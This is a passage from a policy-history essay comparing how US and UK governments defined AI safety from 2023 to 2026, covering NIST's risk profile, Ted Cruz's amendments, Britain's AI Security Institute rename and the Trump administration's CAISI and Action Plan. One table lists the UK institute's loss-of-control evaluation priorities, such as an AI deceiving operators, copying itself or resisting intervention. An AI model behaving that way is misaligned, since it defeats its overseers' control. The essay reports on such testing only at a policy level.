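| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats and radicalising material | Content harms |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data | None of the three |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions | None of the three |
| Harmful bias and homogenization | Discrimination, and outputs that become too uniform | Equity |
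| Human-AI configuration | Relying on a system too much, or treating it as a person | None of the three |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | Content harms |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Partly frontier risk |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work | None of the three |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images | Content harms |
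| Value chain and component integration | Faults in data or software from other suppliers | None of the three |

Three of the categories cover content harms, one covers equity, and one and part of another cover frontier risk. Half of the categories belong to none of these three agendas. No category covers loss of human control, which the Biden administration had included in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

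This makes sense because NIST wrote the profile for any organisation that builds or uses generative AI. A hospital or an insurer that buys a chatbot has more reason to worry about invented answers, leaked records and biased advice than about nerve agents. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarised some entries as dangers that would interest almost any client, such as the exposure of personal data or high energy use.

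NIST already had a category for weapons in an earlier draft. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which works on epidemics and biological threats, commented on that draft in June. The category was then called "CBRN Information", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July NIST had added "or Capabilities" to the name. The change matters because a model that can plan a laboratory procedure is more worrying than one that repeats facts from a textbook.

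The profile still weakly supports the bundling argument. NIST listed weapons, hateful content, bias and carbon emissions among twelve examples of a single category, "risk". But it put them under separate headings and made all of its advice voluntary, so a company could follow the advice on weapons and ignore the advice on bias. This is the mildest form of bundling, and it would have attracted little attention if Ted Cruz had not read from the document five days later.

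### The committee session of 31 July 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee met that day to consider the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a basis in law. Its leading sponsors were Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. The official record, GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), lists nine sponsors, four of them Republicans. More than 45 organisations had urged the committee to approve the bill, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that they included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

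Republican senators were willing to sponsor a bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" nine months after Biden's order and five months after Gemini's pictures. In a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), Blackburn praised the bill for using national laboratories such as the one in her state, Tennessee. She added that it would identify regulations that hold AI back, and help to detect fentanyl and secure the border. The Republican sponsors did not present the institute as protection against catastrophe.

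Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, attacked the bill, objecting that Biden's order had put NIST in charge of guiding other agencies and private industry on AI standards. MeriTalk reported that he then mocked the "extraordinary" risks in the generative AI profile, naming misinformation, environmental impacts and the "amplification and exacerbation of historical, societal and systemic biases". He concluded that the bill would write into law a "radical" institute run by White House officials and people from big technology companies.

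Cruz quoted a real NIST document, but he quoted it selectively. He named one content harm, one equity issue and one environmental issue, and in the published accounts of his remarks he did not mention that the same list included help with nuclear and biological weapons. He also used the document to condemn an office in a different part of NIST, which had published a draft about misuse the same day the document came out.

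He had more of an excuse for that than it first appears. In April, the sponsors had proposed that the institute itself build on NIST's risk framework "to incorporate guidelines on generative artificial intelligence systems", which fairly describes the profile. Under the bill as they introduced it, the institute would probably have taken over this kind of work, so the profile was relevant evidence of what Congress might be authorizing.

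Cruz's description of the staff had some basis too. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, had come from the White House, and Christiano had worked at OpenAI.

Cruz's opening remarks show that he knew some people wanted the institute because they feared catastrophe, and that he rejected the fear. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs "hype up" their inventions as uniquely dangerous, and that "these existential dangers are all theoretical". Like Andreessen, he suspected companies of exaggerating the danger to win favours from the government. He disbelieved the warnings rather than conflating AI safety with censorship, and this disbelief would have led him to oppose the institute even if NIST had never mentioned bias.

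Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* reports that Cruz also said the bill would let officials bring European-style regulation into the United States through secret international agreements. He mentioned Vice President Harris's trip to Britain, but he reportedly complained that the administration had given no details of its agreement with the British, not that she had defined AI safety broadly there. Cantwell answered that such agreements were not binding.

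### Five amendments that failed

Cruz offered a series of amendments, most of which had nothing to do with race or speech. The committee voted 14 to 12, along party lines, to reject one that would have rescinded Biden's order. It also rejected a requirement that both houses of Congress approve international agreements on AI, which Young was the only Republican to oppose. DLA Piper (2024) describes two other amendments that failed, one to stop the president from regulating AI without explicit permission from Congress and another to remove the institute from the bill.

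Axios later reported on an amendment to replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the AI Bill of Rights "or anything similar". According to Axios, no other senator supported it. That is inconsistent with the 14–12 vote, so this amendment was probably a separate proposal.

Young, Blackburn and Roger Wicker, Republican sponsors of the bill, all sat on the committee. Because the vote on the order split along party lines, any of them who took part must have voted to rescind the order while sponsoring a bill to preserve the institute that grew out of it. They treated the institute as separable from the rest of the order. Cantwell, a Democrat, made the same distinction when she told Cruz that the order was not in any of the legislation before the committee. She was nearly right, though the version of the bill that she formally reported in December cites the order once,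 in a clause about public datasets.

On the same day, the committee approved Cruz's bill against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. He was evidently willing to use federal law against one kind of harmful content while opposing federal guidance on others. A conservative could consistently hold both positions, because a fake nude of a real person has an identifiable victim, while officials and their critics often disagree about what counts as misinformation.

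### The amendment that succeeded

The committee accepted one Cruz amendment on equity by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The amendment's language matches section 304 of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the version that Cantwell reported. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to issue a directive on AI and other automated systems. The directive would have prohibited any federal rule, policy, principle or guidance that requires, recommends, promotes or encourages any of thirteen ideas.

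The first nine do not mention AI. They include the claims that one race or sex is inherently superior, that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist, and that people should feel guilty because of their race. Cruz took them, with few changes, from a list about diversity training in an order on "race and sex stereotyping" that Trump signed in September 2020.

The last four are specific to automated systems. Federal agencies could not promote the ideas that:

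- developers should design systems "in an equitable way" that prevents disparate impacts;
- developers or users should modify input data to prevent such impacts;
- they should assess a system's disparate impact or its effects on equity before deploying it;
- agencies should review input data to make sure it fits their view of bias or misinformation and contains nothing contrary to the government's position.

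A system has a disparate impact when it applies the same criteria to everyone but leaves one group worse off, as a biased loan model can.

"In an equitable way" is also the Blueprint's phrase, so the amendment seems aimed at that document. The final item is harder to match with anything that existed, because Biden's order did not tell agencies to check developers' data against official opinion. That item was also narrower than a ban on discussing misinformation, so NIST could probably have kept "information integrity" on its list of risks, but it would have had to rewrite or withdraw much of its advice on bias.

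None of the thirteen items concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Elsewhere, the reported bill would have required NIST's head and the energy secretary to prioritize testing AI for autonomous cyberattack abilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would also have had to consider models trained on biological sequences, which might help someone create a pandemic. These provisions were independent of section 304. The committee's text would thus have banned most of the equity agenda and kept the testing for catastrophic risk, which shows that legislators could separate the two.

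The separation would have been less clean in practice. NAIAC gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin. The obvious remedy is to add more pictures of them to the training data, but a federal safety agency that recommended this would arguably be telling developers to modify data to prevent a disparate impact. Section 304 has no exception for disparate impacts that are fatal accidents. A court or a sensible official might have found a way around the problem, but the example still shows that part of the overlap between equity and safety comes from the subject itself rather than the Biden administration's choice of words.

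### Objections from Democrats and a former official

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint at the White House science office, argued that the amendment harmed far more than Cantwell's bill. He wrote that it "guts" Biden's order, the budget office's guidance and any future federal action on AI, IT Brew reported.

He was largely right about the budget office's memorandum, because checking for discrimination was one of its main requirements for AI that affects people's rights. He was also right about much of section 7 of the order. But the amendment would not have affected the reporting duty for frontier models, the screening of genetic material or the tests for nuclear risks. To say that removing equity would gut the whole order, he had to regard equity as its core. Cruz's critics complained that Cruz had treated AI policy as one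 equity project, and a co-author of the Blueprint came close to doing the same. He was writing hastily on social media, so his post deserves less weight than a considered statement.

The Democrats on the committee accepted the amendment for tactical reasons, not because they agreed with it. A committee spokesperson quoted by IT Brew said Cantwell had let it through to avoid giving Cruz a platform for "divisive rhetoric" and delaying other business, and that there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation". Cruz could take that to mean the Democrats planned to remove his language later.

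The bill itself then passed by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

### What else changed in the bill

The April and December 2024 versions of the bill show that its sponsors were moving away from equity independently of Cruz. In April they copied most of Biden's definition of red-teaming but shortened "harmful or discriminatory outputs" to "harmful outputs". Their list of research subjects for the institute included safety, reliability, security and privacy, but not fairness or bias. Cruz's amendment came three months later, so at least some of the sponsors had already seen the danger in the equity work, or had never wanted it.

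By December the bill was narrower still:

| Subject | April 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Adversarial testing for flaws, including "harmful outputs" | Adversarial testing, with no examples |
| Best practices | "Safe" development and use | "Reliable and secure" development and use |
| People's rights | Guidelines to stop AI from violating privacy or other rights | Removed |
| Generative AI | Guidelines that build on NIST's risk framework | Removed |
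| Synthetic content | Guidelines on detecting and labelling it | Kept |

The December version also denied the institute any new power to enforce its advice. Section 304, which was Cruz's, contained the bill's only substantial discussion of race. The rest of the bill did not mention equity, bias or misinformation. The closest it came was an instruction to consider whether public datasets represent the whole population.

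The bill does not show who asked for each cut, or whether all of them were in the text before senators on 31 July. If they were, Cruz's use of the generative AI profile looks worse, because the institute would no longer have been responsible for writing such guidance. Transformer reported that several of his amendments passed, while MeriTalk reported at least one. Section 305 may also have been his amendment. It required fellows working temporarily at agencies under the act to certify that they would not do work reserved for the government, and required inspectors general to report who was paying the fellows. Effective altruist donors had funded AI policy fellows in Washington, so the section would have exposed the donors' influence, whoever proposed it. Concern about that influence is about frontier risk and the people who work on it, and is separate from the concern about race behind section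 304.

### December 2024

Trump won the presidential election in November, and Republicans won a Senate majority that would take over in January. The bill's supporters wanted to pass it before then by attaching it to legislation that Congress could not easily reject, such as the annual defence bill. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that Republicans were the most optimistic about its chances. Because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, some members of both parties thought the institute needed its own law to survive.

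The AI bills failed because a few Republican senators objected, including Cruz, who was about to become chair of the committee. Axios reported that he objected because he thought the bills extended the approach that the Biden administration and the Democrats took to regulation. It did not report that he complained about equity, misinformation or censorship. By then the bill to authorize the institute contained his ban on equity guidance, but he still did not support it.

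This looks like strong evidence against the bundling argument. If the equity provisions had been Cruz's main objection, banning them should at least have softened his opposition. He had also tried to remove the institute in July, and his complaints about presidential power, foreign agreements and technology companies would have applied even to an institute that tested AI models only for bioweapons risks.

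But December was a poor test of whether separation could work. Cruz had no assurance that section 304 would survive, because the Democrats had said they intended to fix the bill. He also had little reason to bargain, since within weeks his party would control the Senate and the White House and could write its own law. And Axios's paraphrase of his reason, "the Democrats' regulatory approach," could include equity policy, especially since Cruz had quoted NIST on bias that summer and his proposed moratorium named the AI Bill of Rights.

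The other Republicans, Young, Blackburn and Wicker, were sponsoring the bill before the committee adopted the equity ban, so their support did not depend on it. However, the April text had already left discrimination out of red-teaming, and none of them had to decide whether to support an institute with an explicit duty to test for bias. Their support shows that the word "safety" did not put off every conservative, but not that they would have accepted the broad definition that Nelson and NAIAC preferred.

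Young told Axios that he would reintroduce the bill the next year, and that he was "happy to call it something else" and edit it to meet anyone's concerns. He also claimed that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection. That was unfair to Cruz. Whether or not he was right, his worries about secret agreements and the influence of large companies were substantive, and a new name would not have addressed them.

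Cantwell reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December, without the written explanation that committees often provide, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate never voted on it, and it expired when the new Congress began in January 2025. The Commerce Department had created the institute and could still change it without asking Congress.

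## Britain's institute, which also began with a broad remit

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in the same month that the Commerce Department announced the American one, and the two later tested models together. But a Conservative government founded the British institute and included bias in its written remit. If a broad definition of safety is enough to make people on the right see censorship, some of them should have seen it in the British institute.

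### A broad remit on paper

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, the day after Kamala Harris spoke in London. In its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, including psychological, social and economic ones. It lists four evaluation priorities. One, societal impacts, covers biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Another, dual-use capabilities, lists large-scale disinformation campaigns alongside weapons acquisition. This remit went further than the American institute's published goals. But the British institute had little power to act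 on it, because it was not a regulator and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

Alondra Nelson nevertheless considered the British conception of safety narrow. Her description fits the plans for the international summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park that week. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes plans to focus on misuse and loss of control, and to leave misinformation, bias and discrimination to other international processes and each country's domestic policy.

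The summit itself was somewhat broader. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, told MPs a week later that its agenda had included sessions on how bias and discrimination in AI might affect society. The exchange is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, and Clifford said he thought it was. Clark then moved on to the summit's achievements without asking who would decide which bias was unacceptable, a question an American critic probably would have raised.

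### How much work went to each subject

The institute narrowed its plans within months. The table compares its founding priorities with the testing plan it published in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024) and the results it announced that May in its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024). The report now carries the institute's later name.

| Area | Priorities, November 2023 | Plan, February 2024 | Results in May 2024? |
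|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, chemistry, biology, persuasion, disinformation, weapons | Chemistry, biology and cyberattacks | Yes |
| Society | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, trust in institutions | How AI affects people who interact with it, and what they use it for | No |
| Safeguards | Whether attackers can defeat them | Much the same | Yes |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-copying, resisting intervention, building stronger AI | Much the same, as "autonomous systems" | Yes |

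By February, the institute's description of its planned tests no longer mentioned bias, although the same paper describes two studies of it. In one, staff repeated an earlier image-generator experiment on newer models and found that stereotypes persisted. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still drew mostly non-white faces.

In the other study, staff had a language model act as a teenager's friend and recommend a career. When the teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The institute cautioned that it had prepared its summit demonstrations to inform a broad audience, not as robust research. It planned to look next at AI's effects on people's psychology and beliefs.

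The February paper came out thirteen days before Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Anyone in Britain who wanted to accuse the institute of "woke" meddling could have cited this government test of racial stereotypes in image generators, a subject that became a scandal in America the same month.

The institute appointed people with a mix of specialties. In October 2023 its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms. Four months later, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that she and the institute would find other ways of working together. He put Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in charge of societal impacts. Another new research director, Geoffrey Irving, was best known for a method of aligning superhuman systems. The advisory board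 included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

In May 2024, ministers offered £8.5 million in grants for research on AI's effects on society. In *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the UK government said the programme would "broaden the Institute's remit". That wording suggests the institute had done little work on the subject until then, even though its founding paper covered it. Nelson was therefore wrong about the institute's remit, though nearly right about its testing.

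### The new name

Labour inherited the institute when it won the general election of July 2024. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, so the remit still covered some harmful content as crime.

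In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, a Fortune report published as the news broke, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute also seemed to be dropping its work on AI that escapes human control, a danger the press release had not mentioned. But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He also said they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists, not politicians.

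Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, to say that his department would handle the excluded subjects through two programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work on remedies for bias, and the department's AI assurance work concerns safe and responsible adoption across the economy. He did not say that either programme would test new models for bias before release. Neither has an obvious connection with freedom of speech, which was one of the excluded subjects.

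The institute may have had little to reassign. Hogarth said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. A department spokesperson went further and told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities". But the founding paper listed biased outputs as an evaluation priority. Hogarth's claim is more accurate, at least as a description of the published tests. Even so, Meyer pointed out that Sunak had given the institute social questions to study and that it had invited grant applications on them.

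Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", while his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Both statements can be roughly true if the institute was doing little on bias by then.

### Who objected, and who did not

The best-known objections came from people who wanted the institute to study bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut the subject from its scope. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. His complaint is stronger as a criticism of the change in the stated remit than of any change in testing, since the results published in May 2024 had not covered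 bias either.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. His concern, which a conservative who distrusts Google could have shared, was that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, the most powerful internet platforms would be left to decide.

Bhatti, speaking for the Center for Data Innovation, objected for a different reason in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*. She thought ministers were doubling down on a narrow concern with risk, and wanted an institute that helped people use AI.

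Neither these accounts nor the government's own papers mention a campaign on the British right that called the institute a censor. Reporters covering the new name could easily have missed a newspaper column or backbench speech that made the charge, but at least one of them would probably have mentioned a prominent campaign as a reason for the change.

Kyle's repeated assurances about freedom of speech are puzzling. The subject was not among the institute's founding priorities, so he was denying an accusation that had little visible support in Britain, though it had a great deal among American Republicans.

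### Whether American politics prompted the change

The timing suggested American influence, because that same week Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, though British officials gave their own reasons, including a lack of clarity on global governance. Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) mentioned Vance's speech alongside the new name but did not claim that one had caused the other. Meyer wrote that the change "appears to be" part of a strategy of following Trump. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) said more directly that Britain was reshaping its policy to align with America's, but its opening gives no source for the claim.

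The closest thing to testimony about why ministers renamed the institute concerns a different decision, the delay of a bill on AI. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* (Jackson, 2025) cites anonymous Labour sources who had told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Onwurah said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism by Vance and Elon Musk explained the bill's absence. The sources did not say that ministers had renamed the institute for the same reason, though ministers willing to delay a law to please the administration might well have done so.

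Kyle gave another explanation in an interview filmed by Brooksl. He said that after watching the institute study chemical, biological and radiological dangers for more than six months, he wanted to "be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". His word is weak evidence by itself, because a minister who had yielded to foreign pressure would be unlikely to admit it. But the dates partly support him, since the institute had already narrowed its testing by February 2024, under a Conservative government and nine months before Trump won re-election.

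American politics therefore cannot explain most of the narrowing. It may explain why Kyle advertised the narrowing when he did, and it is the most plausible reason for his assurances about speech. No published document or named official's account settles the matter.

### The institute since 2025

After the renaming, the institute continued to work on frontier risk, including the risks furthest from ordinary crime. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the institute announced a research project on AI alignment and control with its Canadian counterpart, Amazon, Anthropic and others. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a minister again described its remit in general terms, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, researching their potential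 impacts and developing ways to reduce them.

In early 2024, the institute had only just begun testing models before release and had 23 technical researchers. By November 2025, it had tested more than 30 frontier models, Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In June 2026, a minister said it had been one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

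Frontier-risk work therefore continued and probably grew. How much it grew is unclear, because these are ministers' own accounts, which give the number of models rather than spending or staff. That running total would rise even if the institute kept working at the same pace.

Some Conservatives still treated AI safety as a security matter after their party lost control of the institute. In a January 2026 Lords debate secured by the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax, his fellow Conservative Lord Colgrain put national security first among the dangers of unregulated AI (Hansard, 2026).

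### Whether a broad remit is enough

Britain is evidence against the simplest version of the bundling argument, in which a broad definition of AI safety is enough by itself to provoke a backlash on the right. Accounts of the institute's renaming contain little sign that its remit and its test of racial stereotypes provoked one.

The comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference, though. British Conservatives had an obvious reason not to attack an institute their own prime minister had founded and promoted, whereas Republicans encountered the broad definition of safety in a Democratic president's policies. The seven months between Labour's victory and the renaming are a fairer test, because the remit was still broad and the Conservatives were in opposition. But that is a short time, and few voters would have heard of a small research body that could not give companies orders.

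Britain also had arguments about online speech. Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act days before the institute opened, and some Conservatives had attacked earlier drafts as a threat to free expression. That dispute was about a law enforced by a regulator. In America, Andreessen and others extended a grievance about social media to AI, and no comparable British figure is prominent in the institute's history. A dispute over moderation may therefore matter only if somebody extends it to AI, which is easier when the party in power already looks hostile.

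The British case also doesn't test whether separating frontier risk from bias wins over people who regard AI safety as censorship, because the institute had no visible critics who held that view.

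## What the Trump administration removed and kept in 2025

Many American critics regarded AI safety as censorship, and in January 2025 their side took over the executive branch. They could now rewrite Biden's policy line by line, so what they deleted is better evidence than speeches or platforms of whether they could tell the three agendas apart.

### Repeal first, sorting later

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, the day he took office, and signed his own order three days later, according to GovCIO (2025). The revocation covered the entire order, including Biden's instruction to collect reports on weapons-related tests from AI developers and his instructions on housing advertisements and benefits systems.

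The first paragraph of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That is a complaint about equity and content, but the order set a different test for which Biden policies to drop. Three White House officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and identify actions that conflicted with a policy of American "dominance" in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions.

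An official could have used that test to keep a bioweapons evaluation, because it serves national security, or to drop it as an obstacle to dominance. Fortune (2025) noted the next day that Trump did not name the policies he thought were holding AI back. He singled out only two budget office memoranda for revision, including M-24-10, which had distinguished safety from rights. He gave his officials 180 days to write an action plan, so in January they had barely begun deciding which policies to keep.

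### "AI safety" leaves the research agreements

In March, Wired reported changes to NIST's agreement with the outside researchers in the AI Safety Institute's consortium, the first sign of which agendas officials would keep. According to the second-hand account in Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told the researchers to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had strongly encouraged them to work on finding and correcting discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly over gender, race, age and economic inequality.

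If this account is right, it supports the bundling argument, because the institute asked its research partners for equity work and Republicans who objected could point to a real document. The institute's published tests don't support the argument, because they covered only frontier risk.

The deletion of "AI safety" along with "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" suggests that officials saw all three terms as one vocabulary belonging to the other side. If they had wanted to remove only the equity work, they would have cut "AI fairness", probably "responsible AI" too, and left "AI safety" alone. But people can drop a name and keep the work, as some of those worried about extinction had proposed in 2022. Biometric Update did not report that NIST had told anyone to stop studying weapons or cyberattacks. The finer details of its article deserve some caution, because it also credits Biden's order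 with creating the institute, which the order never mentioned.

*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. By then many people expected the institute to close. Its director had left, and NIST was reportedly preparing to lay off 497 people. But according to the published breakdown, most of those cuts were to staff who worked on semiconductor subsidies and research, so the layoffs can't show whether the administration was choosing between equity and frontier risk.

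### Lutnick's sentence and CAISI's duties

Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had to decide what to do with the institute. Fortune (2025) reported in February that he had been "full of praise" for NIST, especially its AI work, at his confirmation hearing. In June he kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long. Innovators, he said, would "no longer be limited by these standards". Further down the same page, the department listed what CAISI would do:

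- test AI models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- compare the abilities of American and foreign models;
- develop evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- help industry to write voluntary standards;
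- defend American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

Lutnick's complaint was wrong about the old institute, which could not regulate anybody and whose published model evaluations did not deal with opinions, race or misinformation. "Regulations" makes more sense as a reference to the reporting duty in Biden's order. It is less clear what "censorship" referred to. The provisions that came closest to governing speech were the order's clause on "inflammatory" outputs and NIST's advice on misinformation, and Biden's officials had not justified either one mainly by national security.

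Two sentences after calling national security a guise, Lutnick undercut that complaint by promising that commercial systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

Lutnick could hardly claim ignorance, because the weapons tests were listed below his quotation in a prepared statement. Press releases often combine a politician's quotation with a list drafted by staff, and the two may have been written for different readers. That would explain the mismatch, but Lutnick still put his name to an untrue public claim about the office he was keeping.

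FedScoop judged in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that CAISI's primary role appeared "more or less the same". Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) disagreed in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They thought a focus on security was easier to measure but could be too narrow, while "safety" implied a commitment to long-term risks and catastrophic threats. They also saw OpenAI's influence, because in March the company had asked that the institute become a single "front door" to the government for AI companies.

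They have a point about what CAISI's list omits. The old institute had tested whether models could do software and AI development, but the list mentions neither that subject nor loss of human control. The words "such as" would let officials include both, but a sceptical one could cite "demonstrable" to exclude them. Ted Cruz had dismissed existential dangers as "theoretical" the year before, and this part of the remit would suit someone who agreed with him. It reflects doubt about some frontier risks rather than a belief that they are equity policy.

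Carvão and his co-authors also analysed 10,068 public comments on the forthcoming action plan and found that close to 94% of civil society groups focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The figure doesn't show how many of those groups wanted tests for catastrophic risk, because it counts them together with groups that wanted fairness. Critics of the Trump administration were still grouping the two agendas together in July 2025.

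### What the Action Plan cut and kept

The action plan that Trump had ordered came out on 23 July. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, names the plan's authors as Michael Kratsios (the White House science adviser), David Sacks (the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (in his role as national security adviser). The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is the clearest record of which inherited policies the administration kept and which it removed.

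| Subject | Under Biden | In the July 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Developers had to report test results, and the institute tested models by agreement | CAISI tests models in partnership with developers |
| Orders of genetic material | Agencies that fund life sciences would require grantees to use suppliers that screen orders | All institutions with federal research money must use such suppliers, with enforcement |
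| Loss of human control | Named in the definition of a dual-use foundation model | Research on controlling AI, but no mention among the frontier dangers |
| Deepfakes | Study of labelling, detection and prevention | Support for a law against sexual deepfakes, and work on fake evidence in court |
| Misinformation | A risk in NIST's generative AI profile | NIST must delete references to it |
| Equity | Its own section of the order, and checks on federal AI | NIST must delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion |

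About seven weeks after Lutnick described national security as a guise, "America's AI Action Plan" said that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It called for CAISI to recruit leading researchers and keep its tests up to date. It also argued that dangers in American models were a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have.

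The Trump administration went further than Biden on genetic material. Its policy covered every institution that receives federal money for scientific research, and it called for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation", in which suppliers or customers vouch for themselves. Officials who thought biosecurity was a cover for censorship would have had no reason to strengthen it.

The administration still supported research relevant to loss of control, but justified it by the needs of the armed forces. America's AI Action Plan acknowledged that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which made advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a defence research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, with CAISI as a partner. Researchers who fear that AI will escape human control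 want much of the same work.

Content harms did not disappear either. The administration kept measures against deepfakes and cut misinformation, the same line that Cruz had drawn in committee.

The AI Action Plan also gave CAISI the new job of examining Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. If putting two agendas in one office counts as bundling, the Trump administration did it too, because the people testing models for help with nerve agents now also had to assess the political content of models' answers. However, the plan applied the political test only to foreign systems.

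### NIST's unfinished revision

In the plan, the administration ordered NIST to delete references to misinformation and climate change from its January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. But CSET observed that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, and R Street, a free-market think tank, wrote that the phrase "climate change" does not appear in it either.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) does contain the broader ideas. It warns that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and it mentions risks to the planet. Its list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI includes "safe" and, as a separate item, fairness with harmful bias managed, so even here NIST had not defined safety as fairness.

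The plan may be referring to NIST's generative AI profile, which also has "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework" in its title. The three topics the plan lists for deletion are nearly the same ones Cruz singled out when he attacked the profile, and neither he nor the plan mentioned its entry on weapons. But Cruz was condemning the whole document, while the plan specifies what to delete, so its omission leaves the weapons guidance in place.

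NIST had not published a revised framework by late August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, but its website listed a new version as "in progress". Earlier that month, the site still displayed the 2023 passage on inequitable outcomes, below a notice quoting the order to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. In June, NIST still listed the generative AI profile among its publications and had started work on a new profile for critical infrastructure.

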